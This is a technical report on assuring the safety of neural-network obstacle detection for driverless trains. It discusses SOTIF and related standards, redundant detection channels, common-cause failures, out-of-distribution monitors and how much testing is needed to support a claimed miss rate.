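*Towards Continuous Safety Assurance for Autonomous Systems* (2022) accepts that developers can't list every hazardous condition during design, and proposes continuing part of the task once the system is in service. The system monitors itself for signs that it has met an unknown hazardous condition and reacts immediately, for instance by braking. The developers then investigate, redesign the system and update it. Under EU law, the common safety method requires a list of only the hazards that are reasonably foreseeable.

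This reply is reasonable, but it requires a monitor that dependably detects input its designers did not foresee, and safe.trAIn did not show that it had one. Zeller and Schnitzer report that the project could not demonstrate reliable behaviour in rare cases, and that it had not applied to its own train existing methods for detecting gradual changes in operating data.

The project excluded changes in the obstacles themselves, reasoning that people will not evolve during the life of a regional train. But what people ride, wear and leave on the track is more likely to change. A train can remain in service for thirty years, and a list of objects from thirty years ago would not have included electric scooters.

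## How do standards treat hazards that arise without any fault?

An obstacle detector can miss a person even when every part of it is working. Suppose a train runs through a straight tunnel at 80 km/h, towards an exit that faces the evening sun. A track worker in dark clothing stands between the rails at the tunnel mouth. The camera has adjusted to the dark, so the exit appears as a white patch and the worker's outline disappears in the glare. The trained network finds no person in the image, and the train does not brake.

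With the earlier assumptions of 0.7 m/s² deceleration and a two-second delay, the train needs 397 m to stop. If the network recognises the worker only at 150 m, the train is still travelling at about 67 km/h when it reaches the tunnel mouth seven seconds later.

Suppose a driverless train fails to recognise a person, even though the camera met its specification, the computer ran the approved network correctly and the brakes responded on time. Investigators would find no defect. Engineers could call this a systematic failure, but the rail industry's methods for preventing such failures mostly check software against a specification, and no specification exists for recognising a person.

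The car industry has a separate standard, ISO 21448, for hazards that arise without any fault. It covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) defines as the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies". These are gaps in the specification or limits on what the equipment can do. A companion standard, ISO 26262, covers faults and assumes that the function would be safe if it worked as intended. ISO accepts that functional insufficiencies could count as systematic faults, but it prescribes different measures for them.

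### From specification to triggering condition

*STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) describes the process clause by clause. Developers first specify the function, including its operational design domain, its sensors and how the vehicle should respond to what it detects. For the train, the specification might require the detector to report any person on the track from at least 397 m away when the train is travelling at 80 km/h, in daylight and in tunnels.

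The developers then identify hazardous behaviour without yet asking about its causes. They can apply words such as "no", "less" and "more" to each intended action. "No braking for a person ahead" is the hazard in the tunnel, and "more braking than needed" covers false alarms. They rate each hazard by its severity, by how often people are exposed to it and by how well those involved could control the situation. They also set an acceptance criterion, which states how much risk is reasonable. If a hazard could injure nobody, or if those involved could easily avoid the harm, the developers analyse it no further.

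For the remaining hazards, the developers look for insufficiencies and for the triggering conditions that activate them. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives a road example, a cruise control whose radar has too narrow a field of view for curves. This does no harm on a straight road, but when a slower car is ahead on a curve, the radar detects it late.

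In the tunnel, the performance limit is that the camera cannot capture a dark interior and a bright exit in the same image. The network may also be poor at recognising backlit people. The specification may have a gap, for instance if it requires detection "in daylight" without mentioning glare, or assumes that all track workers wear orange. The triggering condition is the combination of low sun, a tunnel exit and dark clothing.

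Czarnecki and Kuwajima classify conditions by whether they change the system's input and whether they affect the harm that follows from a mistake. Applied to the tunnel, this gives:

| Condition | Changes the camera image? | Affects whether a failure to brake causes harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Worker on the track | Yes | Yes |
| Dark clothing | Yes | No |
| Low sun | Yes | No |
| Poor grip between wheel and rail | No | Yes |

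Analysts can leave out clothing and sunlight when they assess how severe a collision would be, then consider them when they look for the cause of the missed detection. Poor grip between the wheels and rails lengthens the braking distance but cannot cause the system to miss an obstacle.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima add the timing of errors, which the standard's model does not cover. One missed image is rarely dangerous, so they define a hazardous error pattern by how long the misses last. Suppose the tunnel mouth comes into view 600 m ahead. The train can travel another 203 m, which takes about nine seconds, before it must detect the worker. The hazardous pattern is therefore a continuous miss of more than nine seconds. This limit is stricter for rail because a train has much less braking force in reserve than a car, which can often compensate for late detection by braking harder.

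### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO divides all the scenarios a vehicle could meet into four areas, according to whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Testers have shown that the detector finds a worker in orange at noon. | Testers have shown that it misses a worker in dark clothing at a tunnel mouth in low sun. |
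| **Unknown** | Nobody has considered the scenario, but the detector would cope. | Nobody has considered the scenario, and the detector would miss the person. |

The aim is to make both the known and the unknown hazardous areas small enough. The tunnel scenario starts as unknown and hazardous. It becomes known when an engineer thinks of it, a test reveals it or a train has a near miss there. It stops being hazardous only after the developers change something and show that the change works.

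ISO lists several types of change. The developers can modify the system, for example by fitting a camera that copes with greater contrast, adding a thermal camera or training the network on more images of backlit people. They can also restrict the function. If the detector reliably finds a worker at 150 m in these conditions, the train can stop in time from 47 km/h, so it could slow to that speed before tunnel exits that face a low sun. This restriction is easier to apply on a railway than on a road, because the operator knows the direction of every tunnel and can calculate the sun's position for every minute of the timetable.

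Another option is to hand control back to a person. In a car this is usually the driver, but a GoA4 train has none. An operator in a control centre would have to notice the worker in video affected by the same glare. ISO also covers foreseeable misuse. A rail equivalent would be a controller sending the train onto a line outside its approved conditions.

The developers then test parts of the system separately in the known scenarios. To check sensing in the tunnel, they could put a dummy in dark clothing at the exit on a sunny evening. To check the braking logic, they could feed it a simulated report of a person at 397 m. They would measure the brakes separately and finally run the complete train towards the dummy. To find unknown scenarios, they have to explore, for example by running the train for long periods or simulating unusual combinations of conditions.

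Finally, the developers argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO distinguishes the acceptance criterion from a validation target, a test result used as evidence that the criterion has been met. For example, a carmaker might use traffic statistics to derive a criterion of one accident per so many kilometres, then set a target of no hazardous behaviour during an endurance run of a certain length. One criterion may need several targets. If the risk is too high at any stage, the developers modify the system and repeat the analysis. Monitoring continues after release, so a near miss at another tunnel would restart the process.

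This gives a developer a clear order of work but few techniques for doing it. Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer (2023), in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, point out that the standard lists factors to consider but offers no concrete method for finding new triggering conditions. They propose building a statistical model of the known conditions and applying a significance test, while experts examine scenes for conditions the model lacks. The experts' suggestions are then added to the model, which is tested again. Czarnecki and Kuwajima find that the standard also lacks a method for deriving insufficiencies from a system's design and gives little detailed guidance on rating severity.

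### What other documents add

Several other documents deal with autonomous systems or AI more directly:

| Document | Field | What it adds | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Road vehicles | A process for hazards without faults | 2022 edition current, second edition in preparation |
| UL 4600 | Autonomous products | A safety case for the whole system | Published in 2020 and revised since |
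| ISO/PAS 8800 | Road vehicles | Guidance on AI components | Published in 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Any industry | Classes of AI technology and use | Published in 2024, with TS 22440 as its successor |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Aviation | A development process for machine learning | Draft |

The second edition of ISO 21448 will not extend the standard to trains. ISO's catalogue entry for *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* lists the same scope as before and shows that work on a first draft began on 3 July 2026.

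UL 4600, from the American standards organisation UL, requires a safety case for the complete autonomous product. It has long checklists of topics the safety case must address, but it sets no pass mark for performance. Most of its examples concern cars, although it is also meant for other autonomous systems. For the tunnel, it would require the developer to explain how the sensors, the network and the braking logic each contribute to the hazard and what reduces the risk.

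ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI components in cars. Thomas and Conrad explain that it addresses inadequate outputs as well as systematic errors and random hardware errors, and so complements both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. It also gives general guidance on system designs that compensate for a network's weaknesses. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), a preliminary document that ISO must confirm, convert or withdraw after a few years.

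ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains no requirements for an assessor to certify against, though its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to add them. It sorts AI technology into three classes, depending on whether existing safety standards are sufficient, additional methods could fill the gap, or no adequate methods are known. It also grades uses by how directly the AI affects safety. Obstacle detection at GoA4 would fall under the most demanding grade, because the network's output affects braking without a person checking it. The report isn't specific to cars, which makes it easier to apply to rail.

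ED-324, numbered ARP6983 in the United States, is a joint project of the aviation standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International. Its publication has slipped repeatedly. Thomas and Conrad report an original target of late 2024, which EUROCAE later moved to the end of 2025. The draft went out for public comment in August 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). Slides from the same month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a target of June 2026. The working group's current page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists the document as a draft due on 31 December 2026. Its title has also changed, from a "process standard" for products implementing AI to "considerations" for systems that use machine learning. The most practical parts for a rail committee to borrow, the worked use cases and other supporting material, are due in mid-2027.

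Thomas and Conrad expect rail to adapt approaches from cars and aviation in the coming years. For now, a supplier can cite these documents in a safety case but must justify their use to the assessor, because none is an established code of practice for railways.

### A driverless train evaluated under UL 4600

The most detailed attempt to apply one of these documents to trains is a thought experiment by Haxthausen and colleagues. They considered whether their design for a driverless train could satisfy the autonomy section of the first edition of UL 4600. They concluded that it could for freight trains, metros and trams, but not for high-speed passenger trains, because the evidence on obstacle detection only covers speeds up to 120 km/h.

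The first of the evaluation's three steps is to identify the hazards that come from autonomy. Haxthausen and colleagues examined obstacle detection, signal recognition, precise positioning and the supervision of boarding passengers, and found that a failure in any of them could cause severe injuries. Each function therefore has two channels, one with hand-written image processing and one with a trained network. A simple voting program compares their results and reports a failure if they contradict each other for too long.

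The second step is to define the operating conditions. The design has four modes: normal operation, degraded operation at lower speed, remote control and manual driving. Conventional software switches between them according to fixed rules, so engineers can certify this software under existing rail standards.

The third step examines how each stage, from sensing to braking, contributes to the hazards. Most of the new work concerns the software that interprets the images. Its test data must cover every type of object listed in the operating conditions, and testers must also try unlisted objects. Developers have to show that the training data include rare events with severe consequences. A correct answer counts only if the network reached it for the right reason. This condition would help with the tunnel case, because if most workers in the training images wear orange, the network may have learned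 to recognise the jacket instead of the person. It would then pass an ordinary test with workers in orange but miss the worker in dark clothing.

Haxthausen and colleagues consider all three steps feasible, but their conclusion depends on some large assumptions. They treat the two channels as statistically independent, provided that both are free of systematic errors. A weakness against low sun is one such error, and showing that a network has no systematic errors is the hardest part of the task. They argue that testers can do this with less data than a network used alone would need, because the other channel is a backup. They also expect the system to detect when one cause, such as a sandstorm, blinds all the cameras, because the data from both channels would degrade together. Glare that hides only the tunnel mouth would be harder to detect, since the rest of the image stays normal.

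They also left out the calculation of remaining risk that full conformity with UL 4600 requires. They excluded monitoring of the train's mechanical condition because it is unclear how well a machine must perform to replace the experience of staff. "Certifiable" therefore means that they found no fundamental obstacle in the standard, and no assessor has examined such a train on this basis.

The list of suitable trains is also questionable. It omits regional passenger trains that never exceed 120 km/h, although they meet the speed limit. It includes trams, but the design relies on an interlocking to give the train permission to proceed, and trams in the street usually run on sight. Haxthausen and colleagues also expect that, apart from trespassers, people will be on the track only at level crossings and work sites, but pedestrians may legally cross tram tracks in many streets.

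They are stricter than the general conclusion suggests about driverless trains that rely only on trained networks. They consider such trains neither certifiable nor advisable at present, because railways have too few images to confidently estimate error rates or rule out bias.

### When a good average hides a consistent failure

Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2024), in *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems*, start from a proposed GoA4 light-rail system in Berlin that would detect obstacles with front-mounted cameras. They warn that average performance can hide rare situations in which a detector consistently fails.

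Suppose one in 500 dangerous encounters involves a person standing against low sun at a tunnel exit, and the detector misses the person every time. In all other encounters, it misses 0.5% of people. Its overall miss rate is about 0.7%, which meets a target of 1%. If the developers halve the misses in ordinary conditions, the overall rate falls to about 0.45%, but the detector still misses everyone standing against low sun at the tunnel exit. Track workers who are often there on sunny evenings face a far greater risk than the average implies.

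Haxthausen and colleagues address the same problem by requiring errors to be spread evenly over the types of object. They give the example of a system that supervises boarding well overall but always fails for people in wheelchairs. This requirement helps only if someone has listed the group the detector misses.

Hunter and colleagues offer a seven-step method called SACRED for finding such groups early, before anyone builds the train:

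1. Turn the idea into a description of the operating conditions and choose a critical scenario.
2. Identify hazards, both physical ones in the world and "digital" ones in the computer's representation of it.
3. Check the hazards with drivers and past incident reports, and work out the best response to each.
4. Reassess how critical each hazard is. If new hazards have emerged, update the description and repeat steps 2 and 3.
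5. Plan what happens when the system fails to detect or respond to a hazard, and how staff will record and analyse it.
6. Compare the proposed design with available technology.
7. Define the limits within which the train can operate safely.

In the tunnel, the physical hazard is the worker on the track, and the digital hazard is an image that does not show the worker. Step 3 is probably the most useful here, because interviews with drivers who know the line can identify which tunnel exits dazzle them in the evening. ISO 21448 allows such interviews but does not require them.

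SACRED is still an outline. Hunter and colleagues leave the details of each step, including the distinction between physical and digital hazards, to later work. The Berlin system was hypothetical when they wrote, which limited what they could test. They report no hazards found with the method, so there is no evidence yet that it finds more than an ordinary hazard analysis would. Siemens Mobility, a train manufacturer, supported the work.

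### What does not carry over from road to rail

The basic model of ISO 21448 transfers well to trains because its concepts of insufficiencies, triggering conditions and the four areas are not specific to road vehicles. The difficulties arise when a developer tries to rate the risk.

A rail developer must first replace the road exposure data. Carmakers can estimate how often a situation occurs from large accident databases, several of which are listed in ISO's bibliography, and from traffic statistics, but these sources don't cover how often a track worker stands at a tunnel mouth. Railways have few records of near misses, but they can calculate some exposures directly. If the sun lines up with a tunnel exit for 15 minutes on 40 evenings a year, and four trains an hour run in that direction, about 40 trains a year meet the glare, or fewer allowing for cloud. Records of track work could then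 show how often workers were meant to be at the tunnel exit, though they would not include trespassers.

Controllability also means something different for a driverless train. Developers of driver assistance for cars can consider that an attentive driver may brake or steer and that other drivers may get out of the way. With no driver on the train, only the person on the track can still avoid the collision. In the tunnel example, the worker would have seven seconds if the train sounded its horn at 150 m, but might not hear it over a noisy machine. A cautious developer would assume that the person cannot avoid the collision. ISO 21448 permits this assumption, since it also covers cars without drivers, but almost every case in which the system misses a person then requires a full analysis.

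Road integrity levels cannot directly replace those used on railways. ISO 26262 grades safety functions from A to D, based on severity, exposure and controllability, while railway safety integrity levels (SILs) are based on tolerable failure rates. Two of the three road factors also change on a railway. There is no reliable way to convert between the two scales, so a network developed to level B for a car does not automatically meet SIL 2.

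An integrity level mainly determines how rigorously developers guard against faults, so even a correct level would not fully address hazards that arise without one. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) uses driver-assistance case studies to argue that weak perception can be dangerous even in components rated below level A, for which ISO 26262 requires only ordinary quality management. The nearest rail equivalent is basic integrity, which has the lightest requirements in EN 50716. A supplier could therefore classify a detector at that level and follow the software standard fully without ever having to test the detector in low sun.

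## Can several imperfect detectors make one safe system?

A detector developed only to basic integrity is not enough on its own to protect people in front of a driverless train. Thomas and Conrad expect little more than basic integrity from a single trained network, so they look to the design of the whole system for the remaining protection. Developers can pair the network with conventional software, run different kinds of detectors in parallel and combine their outputs by voting, compare the results with a map, or monitor the network for input it was not trained on.

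Combining detectors is attractive because it can make missed obstacles much rarer. Suppose there are two channels, each consisting of a sensor and the software that interprets its data, and each misses 1% of obstacles. If their misses are independent, both channels miss the same obstacle only once in 10,000 encounters. The main difficulty is the assumption of independence.

### What happens when channels disagree

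Suppose each channel misses 1% of obstacles and raises a false alarm once in 1,000 hours, and all these errors are independent. The result depends on which channels can stop the train:

| Arrangement | Obstacles missed | Time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1% | 1,000 hours |
| Two channels, either can stop the train | 0.01% | 500 hours |
| Two channels, both must agree | 1.99% | Very long |
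| Three channels, any can stop the train | 0.0001% | 333 hours |
| Three channels, two must agree | 0.03% | Very long |

Adding a second channel makes the system less safe if both must agree before the train brakes, because a miss by either one can then cause a collision. This matters for the most obvious design, in which conventional software checks the network's output.

### A conventional checker for a learned detector

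In the KI-LOK project, Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues (2024, *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control*) tested a small program that checks a neural network's detections. The network looked for signals in a shunting yard, not for obstacles. Whenever it found one, it passed that part of the image to the checker, which looked for expected features, such as the outline of the sign, and rejected the detection if it could not find them. The checker is deterministic and has no trained parts, so engineers can certify it in the usual way.

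The team also tried a check against a map of known signal positions. The train ignored signals detected anywhere else, and it stopped if it detected none where the map showed one. For each combination they ran 500 simulations, using real images chosen to match the train's position:

| Controller | Runs without a dangerous situation | Distance travelled (simulator units) |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 100% | 6 |
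| Network and checker | 63.2% | 221 |
| Network and map | 82.8% | 248 |
| Network, map and checker | 63.0% | 217 |

The network alone was perfectly safe only because it kept detecting stop signals that did not exist, so the train hardly moved. The checker removed every false detection but also rejected many correct ones. With the map in use, adding the checker cut correct detections from 9,155 to 2,094, although part of this drop is presumably because some runs became dangerous and ended early.

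Using both checks was less safe than using the map alone, which surprised the researchers. They traced the problem to signals that changed. The network would first detect a signal that permitted the train to proceed, which satisfied the map check. If the signal then changed to stop and the checker rejected the new detection, nothing prevented the train from passing it. When the team exempted stop signals from the checker, 80.4% of runs were safe, close to the result for the map alone.

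In obstacle detection, a checker should therefore not be able to overrule a report that would stop the train. This kind of checker also can't find misses, because when the network reports nothing, it passes on no piece of image to examine. To catch a miss, a second channel has to search the scene itself.

### Unlike sensors and a map

The safe.trAIn project used such parallel channels. Its architecture, which Zeller presented in the 2025 keynote, combines lidar and cameras with trained and hand-written detectors. A fusion stage merges their results, and separate components locate the track and the train. The designers chose dissimilar sensors and algorithms so that a weakness in one would be less likely to affect the others.

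A hand-written lidar program could count laser returns inside the space the train is about to pass through and report any cluster above the rails, without needing to recognise a person. It would be fairly easy to certify, but at long range only a few laser pulses hit a person, and the program could not tell a child from a bush.

A digital map adds information that does not come from the cameras. Satellite positioning and odometry, which measures distance from the rotation of the wheels, locate the train on the map. The system can then work out where its own track runs and which masts, signals and platforms it should detect. Comparing these objects with what the sensors detect shows when the sensors' range has fallen, and helps the system dismiss fixed objects that would otherwise cause false alarms.

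Maps do not list people, however, so the check that worked for signals cannot reveal a missed person. Dismissing known objects is also risky, because a system that ignores everything at a mast's position may ignore someone standing in front of the mast.

### A hazard rate in five steps

The most detailed calculation of what redundancy could achieve is *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, in which Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska considered driverless freight trains running at up to 120 km/h. They wanted to know whether cameras alone could keep dangerous misses below 10⁻⁷ per hour. Their basic unit is a two-channel module like those in the design evaluated under UL 4600, preferably with one trained and one hand-written channel. The assessment has five steps:

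1. **Find the causes of a miss.** A fault tree, a diagram that traces a hazard back to combinations of causes, starts with the module reporting no obstacle when there is one. Either both channels have failed at once, or they have contradicted each other and the voter has handled the contradiction wrongly.
2. **Estimate how often each channel misses.** The team proposes sorting obstacle images into groups that a channel processes in the same way, then testing until the samples have covered every group. For the calculation itself, it uses error rates from the literature.
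3. **Test whether the two channels are independent.** The hardware is separate, with different cameras, processor boards, power supplies and wiring. To compare the software, testers run both channels on the same images and mark the pixels that determined each result. A standard statistical test, the chi-squared test, then shows whether the two sets of pixels are related. If they are, developers retrain the network or change its structure.
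4. **Calculate the miss rate of one module.** A Markov model, which assigns probabilities to the transitions between a system's states, follows the data from the sensors to the voter. If each channel misses 4% of obstacles, the module misses 0.16%.
5. **Combine three modules.** A second voter compares the results of three such modules, each with differently trained networks and different image-processing software.

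The 0.16% in step 4 is simply 4% of 4%. Faults in the sensors and the voter hardly affect it, because they are so much rarer than recognition errors. At the assumed two demands a day, one module would have about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ dangerous misses per hour, more than 1,000 times the limit. For three modules the calculation is

2/24 per hour × 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

which is almost 300 times better than the limit.

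Both voters err on the side of stopping. Inside a module, the voter reports an obstacle if either channel does, and passes on the shorter distance if the two differ. If the channels disagree for some time, it also reports a fault to the train's control system. The second voter triggers braking as soon as the three modules disagree on whether there is an obstacle. The train therefore keeps going only while all six channels report a clear track, and a dangerous miss requires all six to miss the same obstacle.

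### What the result rests on

The 4% miss rate applies to the hand-written channels as well as the trained ones, which is optimistic given how poorly early hand-written detectors coped with changing light. If the hand-written channels missed 30% of obstacles instead, each module would miss 1.2%, and the system would have about 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous misses per hour, slightly over the limit.

The calculation also requires a voter developed to SIL 4 and six channels whose misses are all independent. The team describes an independence test for the two channels within a module. It infers that the three modules are independent of one another because their training and software differ.

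Gleirscher and colleagues point out that EN 50129, the signalling safety standard, accepts redundancy as an argument only against random hardware faults. A network that misses people in dark coats is making a systematic error, so a railway assessor following that standard would give no credit for multiplying the probabilities of such errors. The team therefore relies on UL 4600, which allows for remaining errors from imperfect training.

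Later that year, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) revised the analysis in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, correcting the printed hazard rate for a single module. They report that railway industry experts found the input probabilities plausible, including an example in which the network misses 5% of obstacles per processing cycle, at ten cycles a second. However, the group has not measured these probabilities on a train. It tested its image-grouping method on handwritten digits and left railway images to future work.

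The revised report also considers a system with two modules, which would have about 2 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous misses per hour, only twice the limit. Peleska and colleagues suggest that, once the channels improve, a three-module system could use a majority vote instead of requiring all three to agree, so that one module's false alarm would no longer stop the train. On the same assumptions, a majority vote would give about 6 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous misses per hour if each channel still missed 4% of obstacles. To meet the limit, each channel could miss at most about 2.5%. The voter remains a single point of failure in all these designs, and the group leaves duplicating it for later.

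### When channels fail together

A common-cause failure occurs when one cause makes several supposedly separate channels fail together. Engineers often describe its effect with a single number, β, the share of a channel's failures that come from a shared cause. For two channels that each miss a share *p* of obstacles,

probability that both miss = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term covers shared causes, which defeat both channels at once. The second covers the remaining misses, which have to coincide by chance. With *p* = 1%, the result changes quickly as β grows:

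| Share of misses with a common cause (β) | Both channels miss | Compared with full independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010% | – |
| 1% | 0.020% | 2 times worse |
| 10% | 0.108% | 11 times worse |
| 50% | 0.503% | 50 times worse |

At β = 10%, more than nine-tenths of the joint misses come from the shared cause. Adding channels with the same weakness would barely help, since they would reduce only the remaining joint misses.

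The freight-train design is especially sensitive to misses with a shared cause. At a miss rate of 4% per channel, if 1% of each channel's misses come from something that defeats all six channels, the system misses at least 0.04% of obstacles. At two demands a day, that is 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ misses per hour, over 300 times the limit and about 100,000 times the calculated rate. To stay within the limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour, no more than about one in 33,000 of a channel's misses could have a cause shared by all six. A tester would need more than 800,000 encounters with obstacles to collect 33,000 misses from one channel.

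Several shared causes are easy to name:

| Shared cause | How it defeats several channels | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | It hides a distant person from every camera and shortens the range of lidar. | Radar, a separate measurement of visibility, lower speed |
| Shared training images | If no image shows a person lying on the rails, every network trained on the collection may miss one. | Separately collected images, a channel without training |
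| Shared labels | If labellers skipped people half hidden by a mast, every network learns to ignore them, and tests using the same labels count this as correct. | Separate labelling teams with their own instructions |
| One wrong map | Every channel detects the person, but the system places them on the next track. | Finding the rails in the camera image as well |

An error in the train's position has the same effect as a wrong map. If a train is entering a curve with a radius of 500 m and the system places it 20 m behind its true position, the system will expect the track 200 m ahead to be more than 7 m to one side of where it really is. Neighbouring tracks are often only about 4 m apart, so the system could dismiss a person on the train's own track even if every channel had detected them.

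Gleirscher and colleagues call bad weather the one common cause that developers cannot avoid. They expect the cameras to detect it, because thick fog produces a series of identical images without shapes, while snow or a sandstorm looks like random noise. At least one channel should then report a fault, and the train would make an emergency stop. This is plausible for dense fog. In light haze, however, nearby rails and masts remain visible and keep changing as the train moves, while a person 400 m away is no longer visible. The images look normal, and all six channels may report a clear track.

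### Why testing for independence is hard

The proposed independence test has a related weakness. It can show that two channels rely on different parts of an image, which is useful evidence that they work differently, but different methods can still fail on the same image. For example, a program that looks for edges and a network that looks for body shapes can both miss a person in a dark coat standing in front of a dark embankment.

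Channels can even fail together without any link between them, simply because some encounters are harder than others. Suppose 90% of encounters happen by day, when each channel misses 0.1% of people, and 10% happen at night, when each misses 9.1%. Each channel then misses 1% overall. Suppose also that within each condition the two channels are perfectly independent. Both miss the same person in

0.9 × 0.001² + 0.1 × 0.091² ≈ 0.08%

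of encounters. That is eight times the 0.01% that a developer would get by squaring the overall miss rate. Multiplying miss rates separately for day and night corrects this particular error, but there will be further differences within each condition, between a moonlit night and a rainy one for instance.

Instead of assuming how often both channels fail together, a developer could record how often both miss the same staged obstacle. This joint miss rate includes the effect of every shared cause present in the tests, but not of any others. If both channels were trained on the same faulty labels, the tests may use those labels too and fail to reveal the error.

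Combining different kinds of sensor probably helps more than adding copies of the same kind. Radar, for example, still works in fog that blinds six cameras. Peleska and colleagues also expect a mixture of technologies to be suitable, provided each technology undergoes a similar risk evaluation. Nobody has yet calculated in a comparable way how much of the common-cause risk such a mixture would remove on a railway.

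### The price in false alarms

If any of six channels can stop the train, the operator has to deal with the false alarms of all six. Six channels that each cause one unneeded stop per 1,000 hours will together cause one about every 167 hours, or about 30 a year for a train that runs 5,000 hours a year. Limiting unneeded stops to one per train per year would require each channel to average 30,000 hours between false alarms.

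The freight-train assessment calculates only misses, not false alarms, so it does not show whether such a train could keep to a timetable. The hand-written channels are a particular concern because early methods of this kind often raised many false alarms. A developer can make these channels less sensitive, but they will then miss more obstacles and contribute less to safety.

Shared causes of error slightly reduce the number of unnecessary stops. If the same shadow triggers all six channels, the train stops once instead of six times. But majority voting, the usual remedy for unnecessary stops, cannot prevent this one, because all the channels agree. The times marked "very long" in the voting table therefore hold only for isolated errors, such as a brief disturbance in one camera.

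A milder response can also reduce the disruption from false alarms. If a single channel reports an obstacle far ahead, the train could slow down while it gathers more images, and make an emergency stop only if the report persists or the remaining distance becomes too short. This works best at low speed, when the detectors' range extends well beyond the braking distance, but at 120 km/h there may be no time to wait for more images.

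### Monitors for unfamiliar input

Voting cannot help when none of the channels can handle a scene. A run-time monitor is meant to recognise such scenes while the train is moving, so that the train can slow down or stop. The usual technique is out-of-distribution detection, which looks for input that differs from the training data.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) distinguishes three situations, using the example of a car that reads traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign is inside the ODD but may appear in too few training images. A third sign may appear in the training images, but the network has not learned it because of how developers set up the training.

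On a railway, the corresponding cases might be an elephant on the line, a person in a wheelchair stuck at a level crossing, and a crouching worker whom the network misses although the training images include crouching workers. Checking the weather and the line would reveal none of them. A monitor that compares new images with the training images might flag the elephant and perhaps the wheelchair, but the worker would resemble those in the training images.

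The simplest monitor uses the network's own output. Peleska and colleagues note that a network is uncertain when it gives every possible answer about the same score. But a network can also give a wrong answer a high score. Hodge and colleagues report that networks which label each pixel of an image often give high scores to objects that were not in their training data, because the networks must choose each label from a fixed list.

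Other monitors therefore use additional models. Some measure how far an image's features lie from those of the training images. Others reconstruct the image with a network trained only on familiar scenes and treat a poor reconstruction as a warning. Developers can also train several networks and check whether they disagree. All these methods need a threshold, and a more sensitive monitor stops more trains for unfamiliar but harmless scenes.

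Hodge and colleagues cite a result in which CLIP, a model trained on pictures and text, separated unfamiliar images from similar familiar ones with more than 90% accuracy, after researchers had given it the names of the unfamiliar classes. This is weak evidence for a railway, where the most worrying objects are those that nobody thought to name. A railway also needs a far lower error rate. A monitor that examines ten images a second and wrongly flags one familiar image in 1,000 would raise a false alarm every 100 seconds on average.

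For railways, Zeller's keynote describes a monitor called PROWL. It stores typical features of every object type listed in the ODD and marks parts of an image that match none of them. In the examples shown, it correctly marked a shopping cart and a signal box, which were not on the list. It also marked people when their pose hid important features, which could help catch a person the main detector misses.

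The signal box was harmless but unfamiliar to the system, and a train that stopped for every unfamiliar object beside the line would make little progress. Zeller says that separating unfamiliar objects from varied backgrounds is a challenge, as is the extra computing load. The keynote gives individual examples but no miss or false-alarm rates for PROWL.

The safe.trAIn project never showed that it had a dependable monitor for unfamiliar scenes. Zeller and Schnitzer report that it also didn't address whether a monitor could reliably track the network's uncertainty in service.

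An imperfect monitor could still be valuable. In the example with two channels and β = 10%, shared causes make the system miss 0.1% of obstacles. If a monitor recognised 90% of those situations and the train stopped in time, this would fall to 0.01%. For the six-channel freight train with 1% of misses shared, the monitor would have to recognise about 99.7% of those shared misses to meet the limit. Both calculations assume that the monitor does not share the detectors' weaknesses, which is doubtful if it uses the same cameras.

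Monitoring also has to cover ordinary deterioration. Hodge and colleagues list blurred cameras and worn, vibrating sensor mountings among the causes of unfamiliar input, and want monitors to check sensor data and processing delays as well as the network's results. For driverless trains, *Fault detection isolation identification and recovery methods for perception systems* (2026) recommends predicting such deterioration so that staff can repair equipment before it disrupts service.

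Most monitors that flag unfamiliar scenes are themselves trained models, so their weights are as hard to trace to requirements as the detector's. A developer who relies on a monitor in the safety case has to supply evidence for it too. If conditions on the line change enough to require retraining, Hodge and colleagues expect the developer to update the detector, the monitor and the safety case together.

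## How much testing is enough, and does the evidence survive an update?

Developers have to measure every miss rate in a safety argument, whether it is for a single network, a pair of channels or a monitor. An assessor who reads that a detector misses at most 1% of dangerous obstacles will want to know how many obstacles it was tested on, and whether the tested version is the one on the train.

### The number of encounters

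Suppose a detector misses a share *p* of obstacles and testers put it through *n* independent encounters. The chance that it detects every obstacle is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A detector that misses 1% of obstacles therefore has a 37% chance of getting through 100 encounters without a miss, so a clean record over 100 encounters proves little. For 95% confidence, testers choose *n* so that a detector at the limit would pass at most one time in 20:

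(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

The result is close to 3/*p*. The last two columns of the table show how long it would take to meet that many obstacles in ordinary service, if a train meets one dangerous obstacle in 10,000 hours and runs 5,000 hours a year:

| Miss rate to rule out | Encounters needed, with no misses | One train | 1,000 trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 600 years | 7 months |
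| 0.1% | 2,995 | 6,000 years | 6 years |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 60,000 years | 60 years |

One miss raises the first figure from 299 to 473, and two raise it to 628. Testers have to decide before they start how they will treat misses, because otherwise they could keep testing until the numbers look good.

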